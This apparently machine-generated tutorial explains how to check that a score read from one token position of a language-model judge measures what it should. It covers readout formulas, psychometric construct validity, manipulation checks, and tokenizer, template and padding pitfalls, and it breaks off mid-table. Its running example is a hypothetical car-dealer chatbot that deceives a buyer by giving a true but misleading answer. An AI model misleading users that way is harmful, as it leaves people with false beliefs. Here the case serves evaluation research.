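# Checking that a score read from one position in a language model judge reflects the judge's assessment

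## How a judge's assessment is read from a single position

A language model judge is a language model that assesses a piece of text, usually something another model wrote. Researchers use judges to compare chatbots, grade summaries and translations, catch wrong answers before a user sees them, and supply the training signal for other models. The main attraction is that judges are cheaper than human raters. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well chat models follow instructions, lists 1,000 comparisons at $300 and about ten hours for human raters, and at $13.60 and under half an hour for a GPT-4 judge.

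A judge can write out its assessment, and a program can then search the text for the verdict. Many evaluators instead give the judge the prompt and take a number from one point in the computation, before the judge writes anything. The *readout* is the rule that turns the computation into a score or verdict, and the *readout position* is the place in the text where that rule applies. The *construct* is the property the evaluator wants the score to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness. The number may not track the construct, since it may depend on the layout of the prompt or on how the software splits words. Checking this requires some knowledge of how the number is computed from the prompt.

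### From the prompt to a distribution over tokens

Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a used car has ever been in an accident. The chatbot has access to a repair record that shows a collision, but it answers that the car passed its last inspection without a fault. The answer is true but misleading. An evaluator studying deception gives a judge the record, the question and the answer, and ends the prompt with "Does the assistant's answer deceive the user? Reply Yes or No." The construct is deception, and the *verdict tokens* are "Yes" and "No".

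A *chat template* adds markers to this text before the judge receives it, to match the fixed layout of the conversations that developers train chat models on. A marker before the evaluator's message opens the user's turn, one after it closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the reply will begin. So the last thing the judge processes before replying is part of the template, which the evaluator may never have looked at.

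Next, a tokenizer splits the wrapped text into *tokens* and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are pieces of text, and the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often split into several. In most vocabularies, "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are three separate entries.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is a *hidden state*, $h_t^{(l)}$. Each layer mixes in information only from earlier positions, so the hidden state at the third word of the prompt cannot depend on the chatbot's answer. Evaluators usually read the hidden state at the last position, $T$, because it can depend on the whole input.

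From the final hidden state at $T$ (call it $h_T$) the model computes one number for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, its *logit* $z_v$, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot h_T, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

Here $u_v$ is a vector that the model learned for token $v$. The software writes a reply by picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the computation. When reading a position, it stops before picking a token.

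*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives a real example of such a distribution, from a prompt that asked for a research quality score on a four-point scale. At the position of the score, "3" had a probability of 99.7%, "2" had 0.3% and "4" had about 0.005%. The fourth and fifth most likely tokens were a bare space and the word "three" preceded by a space, each with a probability below one in ten million. Commercial services return such lists as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of $p(v)$, when a developer turns on a setting that OpenAI calls "logprobs". They return only the most likely tokens, five in this case. The position of the score varied between replies, so a program scanned each reply for the first score and read the alternatives at that position.

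### Four readouts

The crudest readout compares the two verdict tokens and ignores everything else:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{Yes} & \text{if } z_{\text{Yes}} > z_{\text{No}} \\ \text{No} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, call this a *forced read*, because it produces a verdict whether or not the judge would have written either word. Two kinds of software do this routinely. Likelihood-scoring harnesses, which run models through multiple-choice tests, compare only the listed answers. If each answer is one token, this is exactly the comparison above; for longer answers, the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, the manual for a harness in current use, tells users to specify the model's tokenizer for such tasks, since the harness needs it to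 identify which tokens make up an answer. The other kind, constrained decoding software, blocks every token except the permitted ones before the model picks, so the first token is always one of the permitted verdicts.

A second readout keeps the strength of the preference. It takes the probability of Yes as a share of the probability of Yes and No together:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{Yes}}} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{Yes}}} p(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{No}}} p(v)}$$

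$V_{\text{Yes}}$ is the set of tokens that the evaluator counts as Yes, such as the versions with and without a leading space. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use this formula for judges that check solutions to mathematics problems. If each set holds one token, the sum over the vocabulary cancels and the formula shrinks to

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

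so the score depends only on the gap between two logits, and it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the forced read gives Yes. The same idea stretches to more than two options. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, with the possible answers lettered A, B and C. They normalized over the three letters' logits, then averaged over all six ways of assigning answers to letters, since models favour some letters regardless of content. There is also a version without the division. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, take the plain probability of "yes", which is low when "no" is likely and equally low when the judge is about to write something else.

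AlpacaEval has used a graded single-token readout since version 2.0, released in January 2024. Its judge sees two answers and outputs one token for the better one, and AlpacaEval computes a continuous preference from the log-probabilities. The documentation still describes this procedure. The judge most closely tied to it, gpt-4-1106-preview, is listed as the default in EvalScope, a toolkit that packages the benchmark, but a post under *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum reports that the model went offline on 26 March 2026. Anyone who runs the benchmark with that default now has to substitute another model, and OpenAI plans to shut down two obvious substitutes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. A new judge may use a different tokenizer and template, so evidence that the readout worked with the old judge does not carry over.

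For ratings on a scale, the usual readout is the *expected score*. The evaluator of the car dealer's chatbot might ask how deceptive the answer is from 1 to 5, and compute

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \, P(s)$$

with $P(s)$ the probability of the token for rating $s$. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed this for grading summaries and dialogue. Their prompt is a form that ends with the name of a quality and a colon, so that the next token should be the rating. Their formula uses the probabilities as they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents G-Eval with each probability divided by the total for all five ratings, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, a system that pools the score distributions of several judges, normalize over the allowed ratings too. For the ChatGPT distribution above the two versions agree to six decimal places,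 at about 2.997, because nearly all the probability sits on valid scores. They come apart when it does not.

The name "G-Eval" alone does not show which readout a researcher used. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had it write its rating 20 times at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and counted the results. This procedure averages written ratings without reading token probabilities at any position. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same procedure.

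The last readout bypasses the vocabulary. It applies a learned function, in the simplest case a weighted sum, to the hidden state at one position:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h_T^{(l)} + b$$

Reward models, which developers use to train chat models towards answers that people prefer, work this way. Developers typically replace the layer that produces logits with one that produces a single number, train the whole network on pairs of answers that raters have ranked, and take the number at the last token of the conversation. A reward model would receive the buyer's question and the chatbot's answer, with no Yes-or-No question after them.

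A *probe* predicts labels from the judge's hidden states without changing the judge. The evaluator stores hidden states for texts with known labels and fits a small classifier or regression to predict the labels from those states. Girrbach and colleagues fit linear probes at the position where the rating would appear. Gulati and Wunder record the outputs of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions, at the end of the judge prompt. They keep the 32 heads that best separate right from wrong solutions in the training data and feed their outputs to a small neural network. For the deception judge, an evaluator would need answers that people had already labelled deceptive or honest.

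### Why evaluators read positions

A judge needs one pass through the network for each token it writes, and it may write hundreds of tokens if it reasons first. Reading a score from one position takes a single pass over the prompt. AlpacaEval gives cost and speed as the reason for its one-token output, and reports that a complete run takes under three minutes and costs under $10.

Written ratings are also coarse and unstable. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the better response of a pair (the one GPT-4 preferred) strictly higher in 50.1% of cases and equal or higher in 92.6%, so it tied more than 40% of pairs. A real-valued score breaks most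 of these ties and is the same on every run, apart from numerical noise.

How much it helps to use probabilities instead of the sampled answer varies widely. Gulati and Wunder measured how often a correct solution outranks a wrong one, counting ties as half. With Qwen2.5 7B judging grade-school mathematics, the figure was 0.582 for the sampled Yes or No and 0.873 for $P(\text{Yes})$. Liu, Iter and colleagues found smaller gains. Weighting by probability raised the average correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, whose probabilities were estimated by sampling. A graded score can still be nearly binary. Between 68 and 96% of Gulati and Wunder's $P(\text{Yes})$ values lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Girrbach and colleagues' "yes" probabilities also clustered near 0 and 1, and they correlated worse with reference ratings on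 a five-point scale than expected scores did.

Another reason to use a probe is that the hidden state may hold information that the verdict tokens lose. When Gulati and Wunder flagged the lowest-scoring 5% of solutions for review, their probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more errors than $P(\text{Yes})$ from the same judge. The gain depended on labelled examples from the same dataset and set-up.

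A program may fail to parse a verdict from a judge's written reply because the reply rambles, hedges, or reaches the token limit before giving one. Villuri and colleagues retried unparsed replies with a budget of 1,500 tokens, and their program still found no verdict in 88 of them. Reading the score from a single position avoids this problem.

### A number for every prompt

Renormalizing produces a score even when the judge isn't about to give a verdict. Suppose the judge of the car dealer's chatbot gives "Yes" a probability of 0.64 and "No" 0.32. The renormalized reading is 0.67, a moderate lean towards deception. If the judge is instead about to begin a sentence such as "The answer leaves out the collision", "The" might have a probability of 0.95, "Yes" 0.002 and "No" 0.001. The reading is again 0.67, although the two verdict tokens together hold only 0.3% of the probability, and "Yes"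 may be twice as likely as "No" for reasons that have nothing to do with deception. Because renormalizing divides by the two tokens' combined probability, the score doesn't show how small that probability was. The three Qwen3 judges that Villuri and colleagues tested failed to begin with a verdict token on 12 to 49% of pairs, even though the prompt asked for exactly one character.

If a commercial service returns only the 20 most likely tokens and neither verdict token is among them, the formula has no probabilities from which to compute a score. Gulati and Wunder assign a score of 0.5 when they simulate this case. They needed to do this for at most 7 of 4,883 solutions, but the assigned score looks the same as one from a judge evenly split between Yes and No.

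If the five rating tokens share a probability of 0.003, an expected score computed as a plain sum cannot exceed 0.015. An attentive evaluator will notice the problem, because the scale starts at 1. The normalized sum still falls between 1 and 5, so it looks like any other rating. Girrbach and colleagues found a judge of this sort in Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging. It did not follow prompts that asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no", and both probability readouts failed entirely on it.

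A misplaced readout is even harder to notice with a learned head, because the head can compute a weighted sum from any hidden state. If a template change moves the readout position by one token, the head still returns a score, and the evaluator has no list of alternative tokens to inspect.

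## State what the reading is meant to measure and what would count against it

A readout returns a number even when it has failed, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand what the number should measure and which results would show that it measures something else. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, and most of the methods in this section come from psychology.

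### Three meanings of "the judge's real assessment"

"The judge's assessment" can mean the *written verdict*, the one the judge would reach if the software let it write. It can also mean the assessment human experts would make, with the judge as a cheap substitute for them. A third possible meaning is a state inside the network that represents the property being judged and drives the judge's output.

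Suppose the judge of the car dealer's chatbot gives P(Yes) = 0.04 for deception. When the evaluator lets the same judge write out an assessment, it notes that the car passed its last inspection, finds no false statement in the answer, and concludes "No". Over 500 similar conversations, the reading and the written verdict agree 490 times. Three consumer-protection lawyers then review the conversations. They call this answer deceptive, because a buyer who asks about accidents and hears about an inspection will conclude that the car had no accidents. They say the same of most answers that are true but misleading, and the judge writes "No" for nearly all of those. The reading is therefore a valid measure of what the judge would write, but not of deception.

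Real judges also make systematic errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims and write YES or NO for each claim. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present. A readout that perfectly reproduced these written verdicts would also reproduce their leniency.

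The hidden states might contain information that appears in neither the reading nor the written verdict. The network could represent that the answer conceals a collision and still produce "No", perhaps because it learned in training to treat accurate statements as honest. A probe can recover information that P(Yes) loses, as Gulati and Wunder's did, but the judge may never use that information. A claim to read the judge's internal assessment therefore needs causal tests, which change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output.

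### Construct validity

Some constructs have a criterion, an independent result that settles whether a score is right. For a judge of grade-school mathematics, the criterion is the answer key. Deception has nothing comparable. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recommends construct validation whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality that a test should measure.

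Cronbach and Meehl show why expert opinion often can't serve as a criterion. They imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether a patient's habit of counting the dots in a figure indicates "compulsive rigidity", and who compares it with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Similarly, the lawyers' labels for deception are good evidence but not a criterion, because the lawyers might be reacting to a pushy sales tone.

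Without a criterion, the evaluator has to work from predictions. Cronbach and Meehl describe a construct as part of a *nomological network*, a set of laws linking it to other constructs and to observable things. In their example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations are important evidence against the ambition explanation, because an ambition test should have produced larger ones.

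A network of claims about deception could start with just three: answers that leave the user with a false belief are more deceptive than answers that don't, disclosing the collision removes the deception, and politeness doesn't affect how deceptive an answer is. Each claim gives a prediction about P(Yes).

Cronbach and Meehl also warn about response sets, habits of answering that have little to do with the question. In one test of reasoning about data, scores depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item said. A judge that favours "Yes", or option A, has the same problem.

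One simple check is to compare groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave compared churchgoers with other people on a scale of attitudes towards the church. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, did something similar with six judges, which rated answers already known to be right or wrong. The judges gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt also contained the correct answer. The statistical model that combined the ratings had passed its usual convergence diagnostics, so the fit gave no sign of this weakness.

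A failed prediction can have more than one cause. Suppose P(Yes) stays high after the evaluator rewrites the chatbot's answer to mention the collision. In Cronbach and Meehl's scheme, the readout may not measure deception, the theory of deception may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction badly. The test would be bad if, for example, the new wording mentioned a "prior incident" and buyers still didn't understand that the car was in a crash. Manipulation checks, discussed below, help detect this last problem.

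### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a table that researchers can compute. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the construct it should measure with a particular method of measuring it. Both the construct and the method contribute to differences in people's scores. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between different methods that aim at the same construct, while *discriminant evidence* is a lack of agreement between measures that aim at different constructs. A researcher needs at least two constructs and two methods to separate their influence on the scores.

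The matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected from the literature were mostly discouraging. In one from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A researcher who saw only the peer ratings might have built a theory on the link between courtesy and honesty, when much of it probably came from children giving higher ratings to classmates they liked.

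Here is a matrix for the car dealer's chatbot, with invented numbers. The two constructs are deception and falsehood (whether the answer contains a false statement). The evaluator measures each in two ways, by reading P(Yes) at the last position of the prompt and by asking the same judge to explain its reasoning and then write a rating from 1 to 5. The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which are correlations between two nearly identical measurements of the same thing, such as two that word the question slightly differently.

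| | Deception, P(Yes) | Falsehood, P(Yes) | Deception, written | Falsehood, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception, P(Yes)** | (0.92) | | | |
| **Falsehood, P(Yes)** | 0.78 | (0.90) | | |
| **Deception, written** | 0.55 | 0.38 | (0.88) | |
| **Falsehood, written** | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.41 | (0.89) |

The two measures of deception correlate at 0.55, and the two measures of falsehood at 0.52. Both values are clearly above zero, which is Campbell and Fiske's first requirement. They also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method (0.38 and 0.36), as they should.

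A measure should also correlate more with a different measure of the same construct than with a measure of another construct by the same method. The written ratings meet this requirement, since those for deception and falsehood correlate 0.41, below the same-construct correlations of 0.52 and 0.55. P(Yes) fails it by a wide margin. Its scores for deception and falsehood correlate 0.78, about 0.4 more than when the two constructs are measured by different methods, so something about the readout pushes both scores in the same direction. The judge may be more likely to answer "Yes" on certain conversations, such as long ones, whatever the question. An evaluator who had computed only the 0.55 would have reported moderate agreement between two measures of deception and missed this shared influence on the P(Yes) scores.

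Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the constructs show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. Two constructs have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare, so the evaluator would need to add a third construct.

A bigger limitation of this design is that both methods use the same judge, whereas Campbell and Fiske want methods that are as different as possible. If the judge treats true statements as never deceptive, both readouts will reflect that error and agree because of it. To support a claim about what experts would say, the evaluator should replace one of the readouts with the lawyers' ratings.

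High reliability cannot replace any of this. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. So KR-20 could not distinguish a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong from a scorer that made no mistakes.

### Does validity belong to the interpretation or the instrument?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick's widely cited 1989 definition goes further, making validity an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Michael Kane likewise applies validity to interpretations of scores. On this view, the question "Is P(Yes) valid?" is incomplete until somebody says what they want to conclude from P(Yes).

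Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, reject this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want validation research to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, instead of the attribute's relations with other attributes. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), gives the longer argument and objects that psychology's nomological networks are too loose to pick out one construct. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many things qualify. The objection also applies to judges. A score that rises with the lawyers' labels and doesn't change with politeness might measure deception, or it might measure whether an answer changes the subject.

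The causal account also explains why correlations with human ratings can mislead. If deceptive answers in the sample happen to be longer than honest ones, a readout that responds only to length will agree with the lawyers' ratings quite well. An evaluator can detect this by varying the deception while holding length fixed, then varying length while holding the deception fixed, to see which changes the readout responds to and which it ignores.

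The existence condition matters most for claims about an internal assessment. A judge that has to answer in one token may not have formed any assessment of deception by the position where the score is read. If it hasn't, a probe there can't be measuring one, however accurately it predicts the labels.

Still, the causal definition is easy to satisfy. Borsboom holds that validity is not a matter of degree, and that biased items have no direct bearing on it. A reading that changed a little with deception and a lot with length would therefore count as valid, and its sensitivity to length would be a separate defect. Evaluators need to address that defect too, since it could decide most of the verdicts. The causal view is a better guide to the experiments, but the interpretation view is more useful for wording a claim about a judge, because it requires the evaluator to say what follows from the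 score.

Psychologists often follow neither. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so it is unknown for many popular measures.

### Manipulation checks

An experimenter who wants to know whether anger makes people take risks might have some participants recall an insult, then ask everyone how angry they feel. This last question is a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the experimental change altered the property it was meant to alter. If the participants who recalled an insult are no angrier than the others and take no more risks, the experimenter can't conclude that anger has no effect on risk-taking.

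Evaluators of judges need the same kind of check whenever they edit a text. Before concluding that P(Yes) is insensitive to deception, they should confirm that the rewritten answer is less deceptive, for instance by asking people what they would believe about the car after reading it. This confirmation must not rely on the readout under test, or the argument would be circular.

Psychologists disagree about whether manipulation checks belong inside the experiment. One objection is that asking participants to rate their anger may make them think about it, calm down, or guess the hypothesis. Asking after the outcome measure avoids that, but by then the anger may have faded. Critics therefore prefer to test the manipulation on a separate group in a pilot study. However, a pilot shows only that the manipulation worked on other people, in other circumstances. A single question about anger is also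 a measurement, and often nobody has validated it.

The objection about intervention mostly disappears with a language model, because the evaluator can ask the check question in a separate call, and nothing carries over unless the software passes the earlier exchange along. The difficulty with pilots remains. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) met a version of it in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, for which they built a writing assistant that argued for or against social media. Their prompt produced the intended opinion in early tests, but the assistant went along with participants who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to hold the assistant to its opinion. If they had tested only neutral openings, the treatment would have been weakest for the people who disagreed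 with it most.

A more serious failure occurred in a study from March 2026. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten characters, all played by a language model, through 15 turns of an increasingly coercive scenario. The study varied how many characters received an alignment prefix, an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, giving the prefix to more characters lowered an index of "collective pathology" in English and raised it in Japanese. Fukui then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen3 model.

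A model passed the check if its count of protective vocabulary was more than 1.2 times as high with the prefix as without it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 both passed in a pilot with three runs per condition, but failed in both languages in the main experiment, which had ten runs per condition. GPT-4o-mini's ratios were 0.74 in Japanese and 1.00 in English, and Qwen3's were 0.99 and 1.17. Llama's had been 1.63 and 2.41.

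Fukui kept all the data and took the failure to show that these models respond to the prefix in some other way, but acknowledges that the prefix may not have influenced them at all. The results in English give some reason to think it did. GPT-4o-mini's pathology index fell by 1.21 standard deviations (p = 0.012), though Qwen3's fall of 0.62 was not statistically significant. The index adds private monologue and sexual content and subtracts protective vocabulary, so the outcome includes the property Fukui checked. Since GPT-4o-mini's protective vocabulary in English didn't change, the drop must have come mainly from the other two parts.

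In Japanese, neither model's index changed significantly, and Fukui concludes that the harmful reversal is specific to Llama. That conclusion holds only if the prefix worked on the other two models. Because the check failed, we can't tell whether they are immune to the reversal, ignored the instruction, or protected each other in words that weren't on the keyword list, a weakness Fukui mentions. A second check that didn't depend on keywords, such as human ratings of a sample of the conversations, could have narrowed down these explanations.

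### A template for a validity claim

Cronbach and Meehl ask test developers to report the interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that opinion. An evaluator can put the interpretation in writing before collecting any scores. For the deception judge it might read:

> When the judge sees the repair record, P(Yes) at the last position of this prompt ranks car dealer chatbots' answers to buyers' questions by how far they would leave a buyer with a false belief about the car. The ranking is good enough to choose which conversations a person should review first.

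The reading is meant to measure the false belief, which is narrower than "deception" and easier for two people to agree on. The readout includes the model version, the chat template, the exact question, the tokens that count as "Yes" and "No", and everything else the judge sees. Guerra and colleagues' two figures for the same known-correct answers illustrate why that last item belongs on the list.

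The claim names a population of items because statistics about a judge depend on what it judges. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The intended use matters because a ranking good enough for choosing conversations to review doesn't measure what percentage of a chatbot's answers are deceptive.

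The remaining parts are the rival explanations and the result that would refute each:

| Rival explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The judge leans towards "Yes" whatever the question | P(Yes) is low for the same deceptive answers when the question is "Does the answer inform the user honestly?" |
| The judge reacts to false statements, and not to misleading ones | True but misleading answers score well above honest answers |
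| The judge reacts to length | Harmless extra detail leaves an honest answer's score unchanged |
| The judge was about to write something other than a verdict | "Yes" and "No" together hold nearly all of the next-token probability |
| The judge applies its own standard of deception | Lawyers who haven't seen the scores rank the answers in nearly the same order |

The opposite result in any row counts against the claim. The evaluator should replace words like "nearly" and "well above" with numbers before seeing the scores, so that the thresholds aren't chosen to protect a preferred result. If the claim fails, the evaluator may reword the question, count different tokens or move the readout position. Cronbach and Meehl would treat the revised measure as a new test, which needs validation on fresh data.

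## Confirm which token is being read

The validity claim for the deception judge refers to "the last position of this prompt". Checking which token is at that position takes little effort, and most of the work requires only the tokenizer. This check should come first, because if the score is read from the wrong token, every later test will describe the wrong score.

### Print the tokens

Besides words and pieces of words, a vocabulary contains special tokens that organise the text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three that a model knows even before chat training: a *beginning token* in front of the text, an *end token* after it, and a *padding token* that fills up the shorter texts when the software processes several together. The chat template's turn markers are special tokens too. The check has six steps:

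1. Render the prompt with the model's own chat template, and print the result with line breaks and trailing spaces made visible.
2. Tokenize it with the same settings as the real scoring run.
3. Decode the IDs back into text one at a time, using the tokenizer from the judge's own repository.
4. Print the last ten or so tokens with their positions and IDs, and mark the readout position.
5. Add an assertion that stops the program if any item has an unexpected ID at that position.
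6. Score one item alone, then score it again in a batch with a longer item, so that the software has to pad it.

The first four steps take a few lines of code. In ZhaofengWu, in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they reveal a problem in a conversation of one word, "test". The model comes from RLHFlow, a group that publishes reward models, and its template and tokenizer produced seven IDs:

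| Position | ID | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128006 | marker that opens a header |
| 1 | 882 | user |
| 2 | 128007 | marker that closes a header |
| 3 | 198 | line break |
| 4 | 1985 | test |
| 5 | 128009 | marker that ends the turn |
| 6 | 198 | line break |

The post is about the missing beginning token, which the original Llama 3 chat model has at position 0. The list also shows that the last token is a line break. An evaluator who wanted the score at the end-of-turn marker but took the last position would read one token late.

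A template printed in a paper can't replace this list. *DUET* (2026) reproduces the templates of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Only the Llama prompt starts with a beginning-of-text token, but both prompts end by opening the assistant's turn. A printed template doesn't show whether the last visible word is followed by a line break, which would then be the readout position.

The evaluator also needs to know whether the software applied a template. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability of "True" to track a robot's progress through a task, and adding a template lowered one model's correlation on one dataset from 0.947 to 0.269.

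### Missing and doubled beginning tokens

RLHFlow's developers replied that the Llama 3 tokenizer had received two corrections after their project, and that they had adopted only the first. They had therefore trained their model without a beginning token, and they delete the token when they run their reward model. They estimate that the token changes the reward model's accuracy by less than 1%. They don't describe the test behind this figure, and single scores can change substantially even when accuracy changes little.

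The expected sequence is the one the model saw in training, even if that sequence was originally a mistake. Adding the usual beginning token to correct this model's input would make the input less like the training data.

The opposite fault is adding the token twice. The Llama 3 template includes it in the rendered text, and a tokenizer may add another in front by default. *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) avoids this by turning off the automatic addition whenever the text comes from the template. The extra token shifts everything after it by one position, so a position counted from the start is off by one. A position counted from the end is still correct, but the judge has read an unusual input.

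### Why reward models read the end token

Reward models usually take their score at an end token, a practice that goes back at least to Askell and colleagues (2021). In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they added a special token to the end of every text and trained the model to predict the score there. Fine-tuned models performed better with this token than without it on every dataset tested.

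Askell and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, one or two more words can reverse the meaning of a statement, so the model needs a signal that the text is over. If the car dealer's chatbot went on to mention the collision, for instance, its answer would no longer mislead. Second, without the token, the model would have to produce a sensible score at every place where the text might stop. Both are hypotheses, and comparing models with and without the token can't distinguish between them.

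Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI system for training models to summarize posts. Their reward models learn only from the score at the end token, so nothing in training makes the scores at other positions meaningful. The software still computes them, and the paper prints them for one summary that ends in "leave me alone?":

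| Token | me | alone | ? | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Scores from reward models of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.7. Reading two tokens early would lower this summary's score by 2.48, or about 1.5 standard deviations.

If a summary has no end token, Huang and colleagues call its reward undefined, and their training code assigns a fixed −1. An evaluator doesn't need a substitute number and can report the item as unscored.

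Their code finds the end token by taking the position just before the first padding token. This works only if the two tokens have different IDs. Many set-ups also use the end token for padding. The first "padding" token is then the real end token, so the code selects the token before it. For the summary above, the reward would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token for another reason. Training software ignores padding, so a model whose end token doubles as padding never learns to stop writing. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found this bug in TRL, a popular training library, where it has since been fixed. They also found that TRL's code for training on preference pairs added an end token to conversations that already had one from the template. This second bug had not been fixed when they wrote. With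 two end tokens, the last token and the first end token are at different positions, so the evaluator needs to find out which one the reward model learned to use.

### Truncation can remove the end token

RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, includes a tool that measures how often a model gives the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. One user found that a model's result depended on the *batch size*, the number of items processed together. The result was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

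*A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes how the maintainers investigated by printing token IDs. In the output for another model, an RLHFlow reward model based on Mistral, three of five rows ended in ID 2, the end token. The other two were too long, and the tokenizer had cut them off on the right, so they ended in ordinary text tokens even though the setting that appends an end token was on. Their scores therefore came from the middle of a text. These two rows also start with two beginning tokens, which the article doesn't discuss.

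Truncation may not have caused the complaint. Interconnects calls the two problems potentially unrelated, and the truncated rows belong to a different model from the one the user ran. The maintainers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left. Before the changes, results for the user's model ranged from 43.1% with single items to 47.7% with batches of five. Afterwards, they stayed between 46.5% and 47.9% across five batch sizes. Because the maintainers made both changes at once, their runs don't show which one helped.

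The average scores did not reveal the problem. Before the changes, preferred answers averaged 2.637 at both batch sizes, but the number of pairs in which the preferred answer won differed by 45 out of 985. This model gave preferred and rejected answers nearly the same average score, so tiny changes in score could reverse a comparison. A before-and-after check should therefore compare scores item by item.

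Texts longer than the model's limit still need shortening, which is safer to do before applying the template. Huang and colleagues drop the last paragraph of a long post and leave the rest of the prompt intact. With the deception judge, cutting the rendered prompt from the end would remove the question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and cutting it from the start would remove part of the repair record. Shortening the record first preserves the layout, but the evaluator must keep the entry about the collision, because without it "No" may become the correct answer.

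### Left padding and the last real token

A batch is a rectangular table of token IDs, so the software pads every text to the length of the longest. It also passes the model an *attention mask*, which has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, so that the model ignores the padding.

Suppose a reward model scores the text "It passed its last inspection", and each word is one token. With the end token, the text has six tokens. A longer text in the same batch has ten, so the software adds four padding tokens. Programs count positions from 0:

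| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
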